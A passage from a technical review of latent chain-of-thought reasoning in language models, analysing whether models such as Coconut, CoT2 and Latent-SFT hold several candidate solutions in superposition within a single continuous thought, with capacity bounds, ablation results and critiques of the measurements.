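Thought 0 attends to the two edges that leave r, with half its attention on each. An edge marker's vector has three equal parts (the marker, the source and the target) of size $1/\sqrt{3}$, so a and b each get a weight of ½ × 0.58 = 0.29. The threshold sets r, a and b to 1, and rescaling gives each a weight of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. In the next step, all four edges start from nodes in the thought, so each gets a quarter of the attention. Five nodes remain after the threshold, and rescaling gives the reachable candidate c a weight of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$, while z has a weight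 of 0.

Before the second threshold, c and d have only a fifth of the weight of a and b. Without the threshold, newly reached nodes would start with low weights and could become hard to distinguish from noise. But the threshold also removes differences that carry information. If the graph had another edge, b→c, then c would have twice the weight of d before the threshold and the same weight after it. A thought therefore does not record how many routes lead to a node, just as it does not record the routes themselves.

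The sum also contains no probabilities. Every node in thought 2 is reachable, so the sum records "a and b and c and d". The nodes are alternatives only as candidates for the path to c, on which b and d would be wrong turns. With that qualification, the construction meets the conditions for reasoning over a superposition of alternatives: several candidates are present at once, each leads to its own successors, and the resulting sum determines the answer.

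### How many nodes fit in a thought

Keeping the embeddings at right angles takes one dimension per token, and the two buffers triple that number. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would need 450,000 dimensions, plus some for position, while the hidden state of a typical large model has 5,120. Zhu and colleagues note that the three areas could share a smaller space and that the embeddings could be almost at right angles, but their theorem does not cover that case.

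Treating the nodes' directions as random gives a rough estimate. As with packed features, the interference from $k$ nodes in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Scaling the sum to a length of about 1 divides both signal and interference by $\sqrt{k}$, so the signal for a member node is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the interference is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 25 nodes in 768 dimensions, the signal is about 0.20 and the interference about 0.036.

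Whether this is good enough depends on how many other nodes there are. With a cut-off of 0.10, each node outside the sum has a chance of about 0.3% of passing for a member. In a graph of 50 nodes, this would rarely happen even once. In a vocabulary of 150,000, about 400 tokens would pass. A cut-off halfway between 0 and $1/\sqrt{k}$ separates members from all $N$ tokens only if, roughly,

$$k < \frac{d}{8 \ln N}.$$

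For 150,000 tokens, this allows about 8 nodes in 768 dimensions and 54 in 5,120. Training could raise these numbers by giving more distinct directions to nodes that often occur together, but the number of branches would still be limited.

Crowding also weakens the attention step. Each node in a thought has a coefficient of $1/\sqrt{|V_c|}$, so the match between a thought and an edge is ten times weaker with 100 nodes than with one. The constant that sharpens the softmax must be large enough for the thought with the most nodes, and this constant would also amplify false matches in a network with overlapping embeddings.

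### Whether written reasoning needs more steps

For a graph with $n$ nodes and diameter $D$, the construction needs $D$ latent thoughts, while the best result Zhu and colleagues knew of for written reasoning with a fixed number of layers takes $O(n^2)$ tokens. This is an upper bound, so fewer tokens might be enough. Zhu and colleagues list a lower bound as future work, so they have not proved a strict separation between latent and written reasoning.

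A written search can be shorter when the graph has few edges, at least in a simplified type of transformer whose attention picks out only the highest-scoring positions. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) encodes a breadth-first search in $O(|E| \log |V|)$ tokens, where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|V|$ the number of nodes. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 160 tokens for an average ProsQA graph, compared with about 530 for $n^2$.

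The same work proves a lower bound on written reasoning for reachability by showing that the problem includes parity, the question of whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. The parity of $N$ bits can be drawn as a graph with two nodes for each bit, one for an odd count so far and one for an even count. The path through this graph is as long as the list, so a latent search that advances one edge at a time would also need about $N$ steps. Latent thoughts therefore have no clear advantage on such graphs, and would gain most on wide, shallow ones, where a few steps reach many nodes.

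### What a trained network learned

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions and eight attention heads from scratch, using Coconut's staged curriculum. It solved nearly all the ProsQA problems. A two-layer model trained to write out its reasoning solved about 75%, no better than one that answered without any reasoning. A 12-layer model trained to write out its reasoning solved 83%.

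This comparison is less favourable to latent reasoning than it looks, because the written-reasoning models learned from solution paths that go straight to the destination. They saw no examples of search, so they had to choose the right branch at each junction without exploring the others. In the study of hard-attention transformers, ordinary transformers trained to write out a search on random graphs of 5 to 35 nodes reached perfect accuracy. The Coconut model did well without such examples, and with only three or four latent steps.

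The trained network's attention resembles the construction. In the first layer, edge markers attend almost entirely to their own source and target. In the second layer, at step 1, edges from reachable nodes receive an average attention score of 2.12, summed over heads and the edge's three tokens, while other edges receive 0.04. By step 4 the gap is smaller, with averages of 0.29 and 0.12.

Zhu and colleagues also took the inner product of each thought with the embedding of every node. The table gives the averages from one training run, and two other runs had similar results. For the nth thought, the frontier consists of the nodes exactly n steps from the root. Optimal nodes are those on the path to the destination.

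| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable yet | −0.37 | −0.26 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| All reachable | 3.59 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Frontier | 5.09 | 2.69 | 2.11 | 2.27 |
| Optimal | 6.41 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 9.48 |

In these thoughts, older nodes fade and the optimal node increasingly dominates, whereas the lemma's sums weight all nodes equally. The frontier average includes the optimal node, so the other frontier nodes may have much lower values than the average suggests. If the frontier had three nodes at step 1, the other two would average 4.43, close to the optimal node's 6.41. If it had four nodes at step 4, the other three would average −0.13, about the same as unreachable nodes. The first thought therefore looks like a mixture, but the fourth could be mostly a single node, which in a four-step problem is the answer.

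One possible reason for the bias is that the curriculum always uses the next node on the correct path as the target. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained a variant whose intermediate target was a random node from the frontier. It was also nearly perfect, and its thoughts had a similar distribution of weights, even though the intermediate stages didn't favour the optimal node. They don't explain why. The loss on the final answer may be the cause, since it rewards thoughts that make the right destination stand out.

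This evidence all comes from reading the network's activity without intervening on it, and later tests cast doubt on whether such readings demonstrate a search. The experiment also does little to test crowding, because 768 dimensions leave ample room for a graph's 23 nodes.

### Why training on one path can keep others open

It is surprising that a model should learn to hold several branches when every training example shows only one. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer an explanation based on how training changes a single number, the index-matching logit $\mu$. It measures how strongly a thought that contains a node attends to the edges leaving that node. In their simplified model, the next thought gives node $v$ the weight

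$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u,$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the weights in the current thought, and the sum covers the explored nodes with an edge to $v$. If $\mu$ is 0, the search does not advance. If $\mu$ is very large, nodes with several incoming edges overwhelm the others, including a correct node that has only one.

Training changes $\mu$ at a rate proportional to

$$d_\star - F(\mu).$$

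Here $d_\star$ is the number of edges from explored nodes to the correct next node. $F(\mu)$ is the average of the same count over all nodes, weighted by the probability that the model currently gives each node. As $\mu$ grows, probability shifts towards nodes with many incoming edges and $F(\mu)$ rises, until it equals $d_\star$ and $\mu$ stops growing.

Suppose that node x has two edges from explored nodes, y has one, and 16 other nodes have none. If the correct path goes through y, then $d_\star = 1$. Leaving out the small bonus for nodes already explored, $F(\mu)$ balances $d_\star$ when the probabilities are 44% for x, 11% for y and 2.8% for each of the others, because 2 × 0.44 + 0.11 ≈ 1. The probability is highest for x, but y's is still well above that of the nodes the search cannot reach yet. If the correct path went through x instead, $F(\mu)$ would always stay below $d_\star =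 2$, so $\mu$ would grow without limit and y's probability would approach zero. The theorem shows that $\mu$ stays bounded unless the correct next node is among those with the most edges from explored nodes.

With a loss that rewards the total probability of all reachable nodes, $\mu$ instead grows without limit, even though that loss seems better suited to a broad search. How the probability is divided among those nodes does not affect the loss, and moving more probability away from unreachable nodes always lowers it.

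The proof covers a much simpler system than a real transformer. It assumes that the first layer already copies the edges, that earlier thoughts are perfect sums, and that attention has no softmax. It also considers one graph at a time, with its node labels shuffled. To check the prediction, Zhu and colleagues trained a full two-layer model, which reached 96.2% accuracy on the test set. The difference in attention scores between frontier edges and other edges rose to about 60 over about 125 epochs (passes through the training data) and then levelled off. The difference instead kept rising under the loss that rewards all reachable nodes. After learning to take one step, the model learned the next quickly, and it could extend the search to a third and fourth step before training on them.

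These measurements match the predicted growth pattern, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation of why branches survive. If the 60 is a gap within a single softmax, the other edges already receive practically no attention, and a further rise would change almost nothing. A softmax can also divide its attention equally among frontier edges at any value of $\mu$, as the original construction does with its deliberately large constant. In the simplified model, a high $\mu$ can suppress poorly connected nodes, but this may be less serious in the real model.

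The follow-up also shows how a model can answer correctly when its thoughts weight nodes unevenly. At the answer step, every node gets a score proportional to its weight in the last thought, and both candidates get an equal bonus. Suppose the reachable candidate has a weight of 0.2, the unreachable one 0, and some other explored node 0.6. In the theory, training settles on a bonus of 0.6 relative to the strength of the thought. The reachable candidate then scores 0.8, and the other two nodes score 0.6. The reachable candidate can therefore win with a small weight, as long as the unreachable one doesn't have a comparable weight.

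### The price of more parallel traces

Unlike Coconut, a method called CoT2 specifies what each thought should contain. In *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) use soft tokens and train the model to reproduce particular mixtures. To choose these mixtures, a search program first lists possible solution paths. The target at each step is the average of the states that $B$ of those paths pass through. Setting $B = 1$ gives ordinary written reasoning, and the largest $B$ covers every path.

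One task is to put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best total is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. When every path is included, the first target is an equal mix of the possible totals after one number, 2 and −2. The second is an equal mix of the possible totals after two numbers, 3, 1, −1 and −3. The last target is the answer, 1, so the model does not select a path until the end.

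For lists of four numbers, which have 16 possible paths, accuracy depended on both the number of paths and the width of the model:

| Dimensions | 1 path | 4 paths | 8 paths | 16 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55% | 64% | 67% | 55% |
| 24 | 70% | 88% | 96% | 97% |
| 32 | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

In 16 dimensions, tracking all the paths was no better than tracking one, and eight was the best number. With more room, the model could follow all 16. This fits a bound that Gozeten and colleagues derive, according to which reliably decoding a mixture of $B$ states out of $v$ possible ones requires, in the worst case, a width of at least the order of

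$$B \log(v/B).$$

This is because specifying a set of $B$ states takes about that many bits, and each dimension can hold only a limited number of bits if decoding must withstand noise. The capacity estimate for random directions has a similar form, with the number of nodes roughly proportional to the width and a logarithmic penalty for a large vocabulary.

Gozeten and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can solve the task for any list length, but their construction stores each possible sum in its own pair of coordinates. A list of $n$ numbers has $2^n$ combinations of signs, so the vector needs $2^{n+1}$ dimensions, or about two million for 20 numbers. The search finishes in $n$ steps only because the vector's width grows exponentially with $n$.

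Another of their theorems compares mixtures with repeated sampling. Suppose that at every step a model draws $K$ tokens, averages their embeddings and feeds back the result. One such run estimates the distribution over final answers about as accurately as $K$ separate written chains of thought, with an expected squared error at most twice as large. This assumes that the output for a mixture is exactly the weighted average of the outputs for its components, and that the next step depends only on the latest vector and the question. Soft Thinking also relies on the first assumption, linearity. The theorem shows how much a model would gain if it processed mixtures this way, but not whether any model does.

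In their experiments, CoT2 solved 93% of ProsQA problems, Coconut 90% and written reasoning 69%, all with only 32 dimensions. For CoT2, a search program supplied every reachable node as a training target, which is impractical for most real problems. Rewarding correct final answers can avoid the need for such targets, but it can also narrow the mixtures. When Gozeten and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model trained on single paths, using averages of three sampled tokens, accuracy on the sign task rose from 40% to 53%. The entropy of the model's first step fell from 0.37 to 0.06, so the model now put almost all its weight on one option at that step.

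### Tasks that favour each kind of reasoning

Graph search is one case of a more general contrast between written and latent reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) represents a problem as a network of small operations, each of which needs the results of earlier ones. A written chain of thought can work through the network one operation per token, so the number of steps grows with the network's size. Latent thought can carry out all the operations at the same depth together, so the number of steps grows with the depth. For example, adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions, but only six rounds if each round adds the remaining numbers in pairs. The latent model in their proof takes fewer steps but needs many more parameters, by a factor of up to the size of the network of operations.

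They then compare what the two methods can compute in $\log^k n$ steps on an input of length $n$. Latent thought can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{TC}^k$, the class that circuits of moderate size and depth $\log^k n$ can solve. Written reasoning with the same number of steps stays within $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$, the class for circuits shallower by a factor of $\log n$. Tokens carry so little information that a shallow circuit can examine every possible string of $\log n$ tokens at once. Writing them one after another therefore adds no real depth. Latent thought is strictly more powerful if $\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}$ is smaller than $\mathsf{TC}^k$, which Xu and Sato assume.

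Their experiments point the same way. The table gives accuracy for looped transformers and for written reasoning trained on the steps of explicit algorithms.

| Task | 2 loops | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 group elements | 0.8% | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Graph reachability | 80.8% | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.0% | 88.2% | 100% |
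| Arithmetic expressions | 43.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 47.3% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
| Edit distance between strings | 57.3% | 72.9% | 86.2% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

The first task resembles adding 64 numbers, and the looped model solved it with six loops, the number of rounds it would take to add the numbers in pairs. A loop requires more computation than a token, because it recomputes the vectors at every position, while a token adds one position to a stored record. Xu and Sato argue that the two take comparable time because parallel hardware handles a loop efficiently.

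A looped transformer has a separate vector at each position, so it can keep different nodes or partial results in different vectors. Xu and Sato chose it for their experiments because it was easier to train than Coconut. Their theorems cover both designs, but their experiments are evidence for parallel work across many vectors and do not test whether a single vector can hold several candidates.

Having many vectors can also shorten a search. If every position stores which nodes its own node can reach, one round can join two known stretches of path and double the distance covered. In Xu and Sato's experiments, the number of loops needed for reachability grew only logarithmically with the size of the graph. But a looped model does not always learn this shortcut. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports a model that needed at least $N$ rounds to decide whether a path of $N$ edges existed.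 With one round fewer, its accuracy fell to chance. It was trained on paths of up to five edges and could handle eight, but failed at ten.

Written reasoning has the advantage in approximate counting and sampling. For example, a program may need to estimate how many combinations of true and false satisfy a long logical formula. Checking every combination would take far too long, but the program can test random ones and extrapolate. A model that writes out its reasoning can do the same, because sampling tokens supplies the randomness. The latent models in Xu and Sato's analysis compute deterministically until they produce an output token. If some counting problems have an efficient randomised approximation but no efficient deterministic one, written reasoning can solve problems that these models cannot, even if both may take many steps. In a test on colouring graphs so that neighbouring nodes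 differ, written reasoning produced each valid colouring nearly equally often, whereas the looped model mostly produced a smaller subset.

This advantage comes from random sampling rather than from the use of words. CoT2 makes latent reasoning random by averaging $K$ sampled tokens, so Xu and Sato's result for deterministic models does not apply to it. With a small $K$, such a model could explore different paths on each run and still carry several candidates in each thought, although each draw would omit some possibilities that a full mixture keeps.

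## Tests of whether trained latent reasoners use superposition

A network with carefully chosen weights can search with superposed thoughts, but training might never find such weights. The claim that training does find them goes back to the paper that introduced Coconut. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ProsQA and on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. On ProsQA, Coconut reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the same model trained to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, it reached 34.1%, below the 42.9% for written reasoning but well above the 16.5% for a model trained to answer directly.

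### The original evidence for a search

To find out what the latent thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues stopped the latent reasoning early and made the model continue in words. They calculated the probability that it would name each category next. In one puzzle, four categories were one step away from the starting point, "Alex". After one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only through a different category, "grimpus". The model could not have reached "rorpus" if it had followed only "lempus" after the first thought, so Hao and colleagues compared the process to breadth-first search.

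Results across the test set seemed to support them. The model spread probability more widely over the leading candidates after the first thought than after the second. It also judged categories near the end of a path more accurately than those further back, which would explain why it helps to keep several candidates until they are easier to judge.

However, the spread might not come from the thoughts, because the model can attend to the whole question when it returns to words and work out the options then. The method therefore measures what the model would write after a thought, which may differ from what the thought contains.

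The same paper includes several variants that give more reason for doubt. In one, the curriculum deleted the written steps in the usual order but put no thoughts in their place. In another, pause tokens replaced the thoughts. A pause token is a learned vector that is the same for every question, so it gives the model an extra position to compute in without feeding a hidden state back as input.

| Training method | ProsQA | GSM8K |
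|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Direct answers | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut's curriculum without thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Coconut's curriculum with pause tokens | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Thoughts without the curriculum | 76.1% | 14.4% |

The apparent search was found on ProsQA, where the thoughts made almost no difference to accuracy. The curriculum alone produced 18 of the 19.5 points by which Coconut beat written reasoning there. On GSM8K, by contrast, feeding thoughts back added 10 points over pause tokens.

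### What happens when the thoughts are gone

These variants show that a model can learn ProsQA without thoughts, but a model trained with thoughts might still rely on them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models with Coconut's curriculum, then removing every thought and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. GPT-2's accuracy stayed at 99.0%, and the largest drop was from 93.3% to 92.3%, in the smallest SmolLM2 model.

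Two other groups had similar results. Aswal and colleagues found that removing the thoughts from their fine-tuned GPT-2 changed the outcome on only one of 500 test puzzles. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, kept the thoughts but added random noise more than 100 times their size. Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA stayed at 99.4% with Llama-3.2-1B, but with GPT-2 it fell from 97.8% to 89.0% in one comparison and did not fall in another.

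Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also used the logit lens at each reasoning position. In the model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next category dominated until the last step, when the final answer became dominant. In fine-tuned Coconut, the final answer dominated from the start. They conclude that this model finds the answer while reading the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

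Measurements by Aswal and colleagues fit this account. They tried to predict each thought from earlier ones, using either a linear map or a small neural network. On ProsQA, neither did meaningfully better than assuming the next thought would equal the previous one. In a search, each thought should differ from the previous one as the model reaches new nodes.

The latent thoughts may still help with a few difficult puzzles. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that GPT-2 solved 17 of 500 test puzzles only with its thoughts. On these puzzles, the final answer received just 25–35% of the probability during the latent steps, so the model had not determined it in advance.

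Rizvi-Martel's and Cui's groups call the model's usual method a shortcut, but it may involve real reasoning. GPT-2 has 12 layers and a separate vector at every position in the question, which might be enough for a graph search of three to six steps, and it could hold several candidates at once during the search. Cui and colleagues suspect that the model instead relies on superficial cues in the puzzles, but their tests do not distinguish between these explanations. The experiments show only that little of the computation happens in the thoughts.

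### How a search pattern can go unused

If the thoughts contribute so little on ProsQA, the pattern that looked like a search needs another explanation. Aswal and colleagues repeated the original measurement on Coconut and on a model trained with pause tokens under the same curriculum. They measured how often the most probable candidate lay on a route to the answer, and how evenly the probability was spread across the candidates, with 1 meaning that all were equally likely.

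| Thoughts so far | Coconut: spread | Pause tokens: spread | Coconut: best candidate correct | Pause tokens: best candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 63% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 85% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 93% | 97% |

Both models seem to start with several routes and then narrow them down, although only Coconut feeds anything back as input. The early spread is also less meaningful than it looks, because after one thought the candidates' combined probability rounded to zero in both models. The spread describes the relative chances of words that neither model was likely to write.

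Changing the curriculum had a much larger effect. In another version of Coconut, 30% of the training updates came from stages other than the current one. This version put 97% of its probability on the candidates after the first thought, and less as the thoughts continued. It used the same feedback loop as ordinary Coconut, so the loop cannot determine the pattern.

The curriculum plausibly explains this. At an earlier stage of training, the model learned to write the third step of a solution after the thoughts that replaced the first two. If an experimenter later interrupts it at the same point, it may still produce a suitable third step by looking at the question. The model need not use this ability to reach its final answer. A pattern can be easy to decode because the model once needed to produce it, or because decoding makes the model compute it.

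The control shows that the pattern is not evidence that the feedback loop performs a search. It does not show that superposition is absent, because a model could also compute several candidates at a pause token, using the question and its ordinary layers.

The causal tests agree that the thoughts contribute little. In their causal tracing, Aswal and colleagues used a different puzzle as the altered prompt and scored how much of the original output came back:

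$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{original}, \text{restored})}{D(\text{original}, \text{altered})}.$$

Here $D$ is the difference between two sets of output probabilities. Full recovery gives 1 and no recovery gives 0. On ProsQA, restoring the states at the question's positions recovered much of the original output, while restoring the thoughts recovered almost none.

Aswal and colleagues nevertheless argue against dividing thoughts into used and unused. They looked for the directions in which a small change to a thought would most affect the error at the answer. For GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, about 12 of the 768 dimensions accounted for 95% of this sensitivity, measured by squared gradients. The thought's component along these directions had only 2.6% of the thought's length. Removing this component left accuracy intact, but amplifying it by large factors, up to 100, changed far more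 answers than amplifying random directions did. The thoughts can influence the answer, but at their normal strength they rarely do. Such extreme amplification may also push the model into states it would never reach on its own.

### Small networks that do need their thoughts

The best evidence for superposition comes from transformers that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with 40 tokens. The curriculum resembled the one used to test the two-layer proof. The network had to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. It never trained on the complete written solution.

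In the two-layer network, several competing candidates were visible in the same thought. The correct next node received the most probability, but its wrong neighbours received a significant share. The favoured nodes changed from step to step, unlike in fine-tuned GPT-2. A network that had first learned to write out its reasoning showed much the same pattern.

Removing the thoughts also lowered accuracy, from 94.5% to 13.8% in one run and from 96.0% to 30.9% on average over three runs. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so a network at 13.8% must be either outputting other nodes or systematically choosing the wrong answer. It has therefore lost more than the result of a search. The network may use the number of thoughts to determine which step to report, and without them it may not reach the final one. Inserting thoughts from another puzzle would test their content better,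 because it would keep their number the same.

Deeper networks relied less on their thoughts. Over three runs, removing the thoughts lowered scores by an average of about 65 points with two layers and 64 with four, but only 15 with eight and 17 with twelve. The figures for four and twelve layers varied greatly between runs. On three-step puzzles, the final answer appeared early in the thoughts of the eight- and twelve-layer networks, much as it did in GPT-2. More layers may let a network finish most of its computation before the first thought.

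Width had a clearer effect on accuracy. Among networks with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 dimensions solved 96.0% of the puzzles, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions solved 72.4%. The next table shows the effect of changing only the width of a two-layer network.

| Dimensions | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.9% | 62.3% |
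| 128 | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 75.4% | 27.2% |
| 384 | 91.6% | 57.8% |
| 768 | 96.7% | 32.0% |

Adding layers did not make up for a lack of width. With 64 dimensions, even 12 layers reached only 68.3%.

This fits the idea that a thought needs room for many nodes, but the threshold is unlikely to be a basic limit on capacity. With 40 tokens, the construction by Zhu, Hao and colleagues needs 120 dimensions for its content and buffers, plus some for position. A width of 256 should therefore be enough, yet the trained network solved only three quarters of the puzzles. In the CoT2 experiments by Gozeten and colleagues, Coconut solved 90% of ProsQA problems with 32 dimensions. The width a network needs evidently depends on how it is trained and how the puzzles are encoded.

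### Pretraining or the curriculum

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute much of the contrast between GPT-2 and the small networks to pretraining on ordinary text, which rewards a model for committing to one next token. But their curricula also differed. GPT-2 trained on all the remaining steps and the answer at every stage, which rewarded finding the answer directly from the question, while the small networks trained on one node at a time.

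An experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They made two changes to Coconut's curriculum for pretrained GPT-2. Later stages kept examples from earlier ones, and early stages trained the model only on the next step. With either change alone, the model still solved more than 93% of ProsQA puzzles when noise replaced the useful content of its thoughts. With both changes, it solved 93.6% normally and 4.4% with noise.

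Pretraining therefore does not prevent a model from depending on its thoughts. The experiment does not show whether these thoughts hold several nodes or only one, and 4.4% is again far below chance. Removing a single branch from a thought would be a worthwhile test on this pretrained model.

### Useful thoughts without rival candidates

On arithmetic, the thoughts matter much more. Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on GSM8K problems and removed the thoughts at test time:

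| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut's 28-point drop probably overstates how much its thoughts compute. In the original study, GPT-2 trained from the start to answer directly reached 16.5%, so a fall to 7.7% suggests that the unfamiliar format also disrupted the model. The nine-point lead over pause tokens is a better estimate of what the feedback contributes, and is close to the ten points that Hao and colleagues found.

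The version with mixed stages did better without thoughts. Its training kept including other stages, possibly fully written solutions, so it may have gone back to writing out its reasoning. This would explain why its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written reasoning. If so, removing the thoughts changed how the model reasoned as well as what information it had.

Causal tracing gave further evidence that the thoughts carry useful results. In GPT-2 with either Coconut or CODI, Aswal and colleagues found that restoring all the thoughts on an altered arithmetic problem recovered more of the original output than restoring the question did. Removing the sensitive part of Coconut's thoughts, about 127 dimensions, lowered accuracy, but removing as many random dimensions did not. In Llama-3.2-1B, the results for Coconut were mixed. Removing its thoughts reduced accuracy from 33.2%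 to 12.1%, but restoring them on an altered problem recovered almost none of the original output.

None of this requires superposition. In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A model could store 9, the number of eggs left, in one thought and use it to calculate $18 in the next. Removing the thought that holds 9 could cause a wrong answer even if the model never represented an alternative to 9. Latent thoughts can also help by providing more rounds of computation or by carrying a value that has no convenient name.

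Aswal and colleagues found that about 11% of Coconut's thoughts and 13% of CODI's showed at least two intermediate results from the written solution, compared with 23% for pause tokens, which were less useful. These thoughts are not necessarily superpositions of alternatives. If a thought shows both 9 and 18, for example, both numbers are correct results from the same solution.

### How many continuations a thought leaves open

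Cui and colleagues tried to measure alternatives by sampling many completions of a solution. They used GPT-2 on GSM8K, with a version of Coconut whose later training stages also included examples from earlier ones. After a given number of thoughts, the model sampled the remaining steps 100 times. For comparison, a model that reasoned in words took the most probable token throughout the same number of initial steps, then sampled the rest.

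| Initial steps | Distinct answers: latent | Distinct answers: written | At least one correct: latent | At least one correct: written | Most common answer correct: latent | Most common answer correct: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 9.3 | 82% | 62% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 76% | 48% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 69% | 44% | 39.4% | 43.6% |

The latent model left far more answers possible, and these included the correct one more often. But it was no better at making the correct answer the most common. Cui and colleagues conclude that a thought can encode several possibilities even if the model can't pick out the right one.

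The results also have a simpler explanation. A thought that recorded the numbers inaccurately would spread the model's probability over many answers, a few of them correct by chance. The written model's answers could vary less because the experiment fixed the words of its first steps. Here too, removing one candidate at a time would be a better test of whether the thought contains distinct plans.

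Cui and colleagues regard the falling number of answers as evidence against a full breadth-first search, which should accumulate more possibilities as it goes deeper. The number of distinct next steps also eventually fell, from 20.4 after two thoughts to 15.8 after five. But a good search may discard unpromising branches, so a decline alone does not rule out a search. Both models also have fewer steps left in which to diverge after each thought.

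The study proposes a trade-off in how strongly training supervises a model's thoughts. Coconut and CODI put few direct constraints on them, which makes them easier to bypass. Stronger supervision specifies what the thoughts should contain, but may leave less room for alternatives. CoLaR, for example, trains each thought to match an average of several token representations. Its accuracy on ProsQA in Llama-3.2-1B fell from 98.2% to 60.9% when there was noise in its thoughts. In GPT-2, it produced only 3.2 distinct answers per arithmetic problem, compared with 15.8 for the modified Coconut.

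SIM-CoT's results fit the trade-off less well. It requires a decoder to recover a written step from each thought, so its supervision is also strong. But with noise it solved 97.6% of ProsQA puzzles in Llama, and it produced more distinct arithmetic answers than CODI in both models. The target of the supervision seems to matter as well as its strength.

### Several solutions in one soft token

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious positive claim. Its method, Latent-SFT, trains the model to produce and understand soft tokens. An encoder first compresses each group of two or four tokens in a written solution into a weighted average of token embeddings, from which the model must be able to continue the solution. The model then learns to generate the weights itself, with random noise in the targets to keep it from memorising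 them.

With Latent-SFT, Llama-3.2-1B solved 52.4% of GSM8K problems using an average of 12.8 latent thoughts. Written reasoning reached 49.4% with an average of 70.1 tokens, and Coconut reached 23.1%. Latent-SFT's accuracy was only 41.1% when it fed back hidden states instead of averaged embeddings, so the form of the thoughts made a large difference.

A model with seven billion parameters also improved on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, from 73.8% with written reasoning to 79.8%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, its score rose from 17.7% to 19.2%. But all the models were limited to about 4,000 tokens, and the written solutions to AIME problems averaged 4,016. The limit probably cut many of them off, which favours a method with shorter reasoning.

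To test for superposition, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative correct solutions to the GSM8K problems. They divided each solution $m$ into pieces and matched one piece to each of the $T$ latent thoughts. The mass $q_{m,t}$ is the total weight that thought $t$ gives to the tokens in the matching piece, counting only its 100 most probable tokens. Apart from a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, the calculation is

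$$s_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_{m,t}, \qquad P_m = \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_m P_m \log P_m\Big).$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of solutions that the thoughts support. It is 1 if all the evidence favours one solution and 3 if it favours three equally. Deng and colleagues treat anything above 1.7 as a sign of parallel reasoning, and found an average between 3 and 4.

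This measure can be high without superposition, because solutions to the same problem share many numbers and symbols. If every thought put all its weight on a single token shared by three solutions, $N_{\text{eff}}$ would be 3, even though none of the thoughts would be a mixture.

Averaging the logarithms over the thoughts also understates differences between solutions. Suppose there are two solutions and 12 thoughts, and every thought gives the first solution twice the weight of the second. The formula assigns them probabilities of two thirds and one third, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.89, above the threshold. Multiplying the evidence from all 12 thoughts, as one would to find the probability of a whole sequence, favours the first solution by 4,096 to 1, which would make $N_{\text{eff}}$ almost exactly 1.

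A mixture of tokens in a thought may also represent consecutive parts of one solution rather than competing solutions, because each thought compresses several successive tokens. A thought might contain "16", "−" and "3" because all three belong to one calculation. Deng and colleagues found that a thought's most probable tokens usually include more than one token from a single written solution.

Latent-SFT therefore provides good evidence that a model can learn to reason efficiently with mixtures of tokens, and that these mixtures are compatible with several correct solutions. The study does not test whether the model works on those solutions separately. Removing the tokens that occur in only one solution could test this.

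### Soft tokens without training

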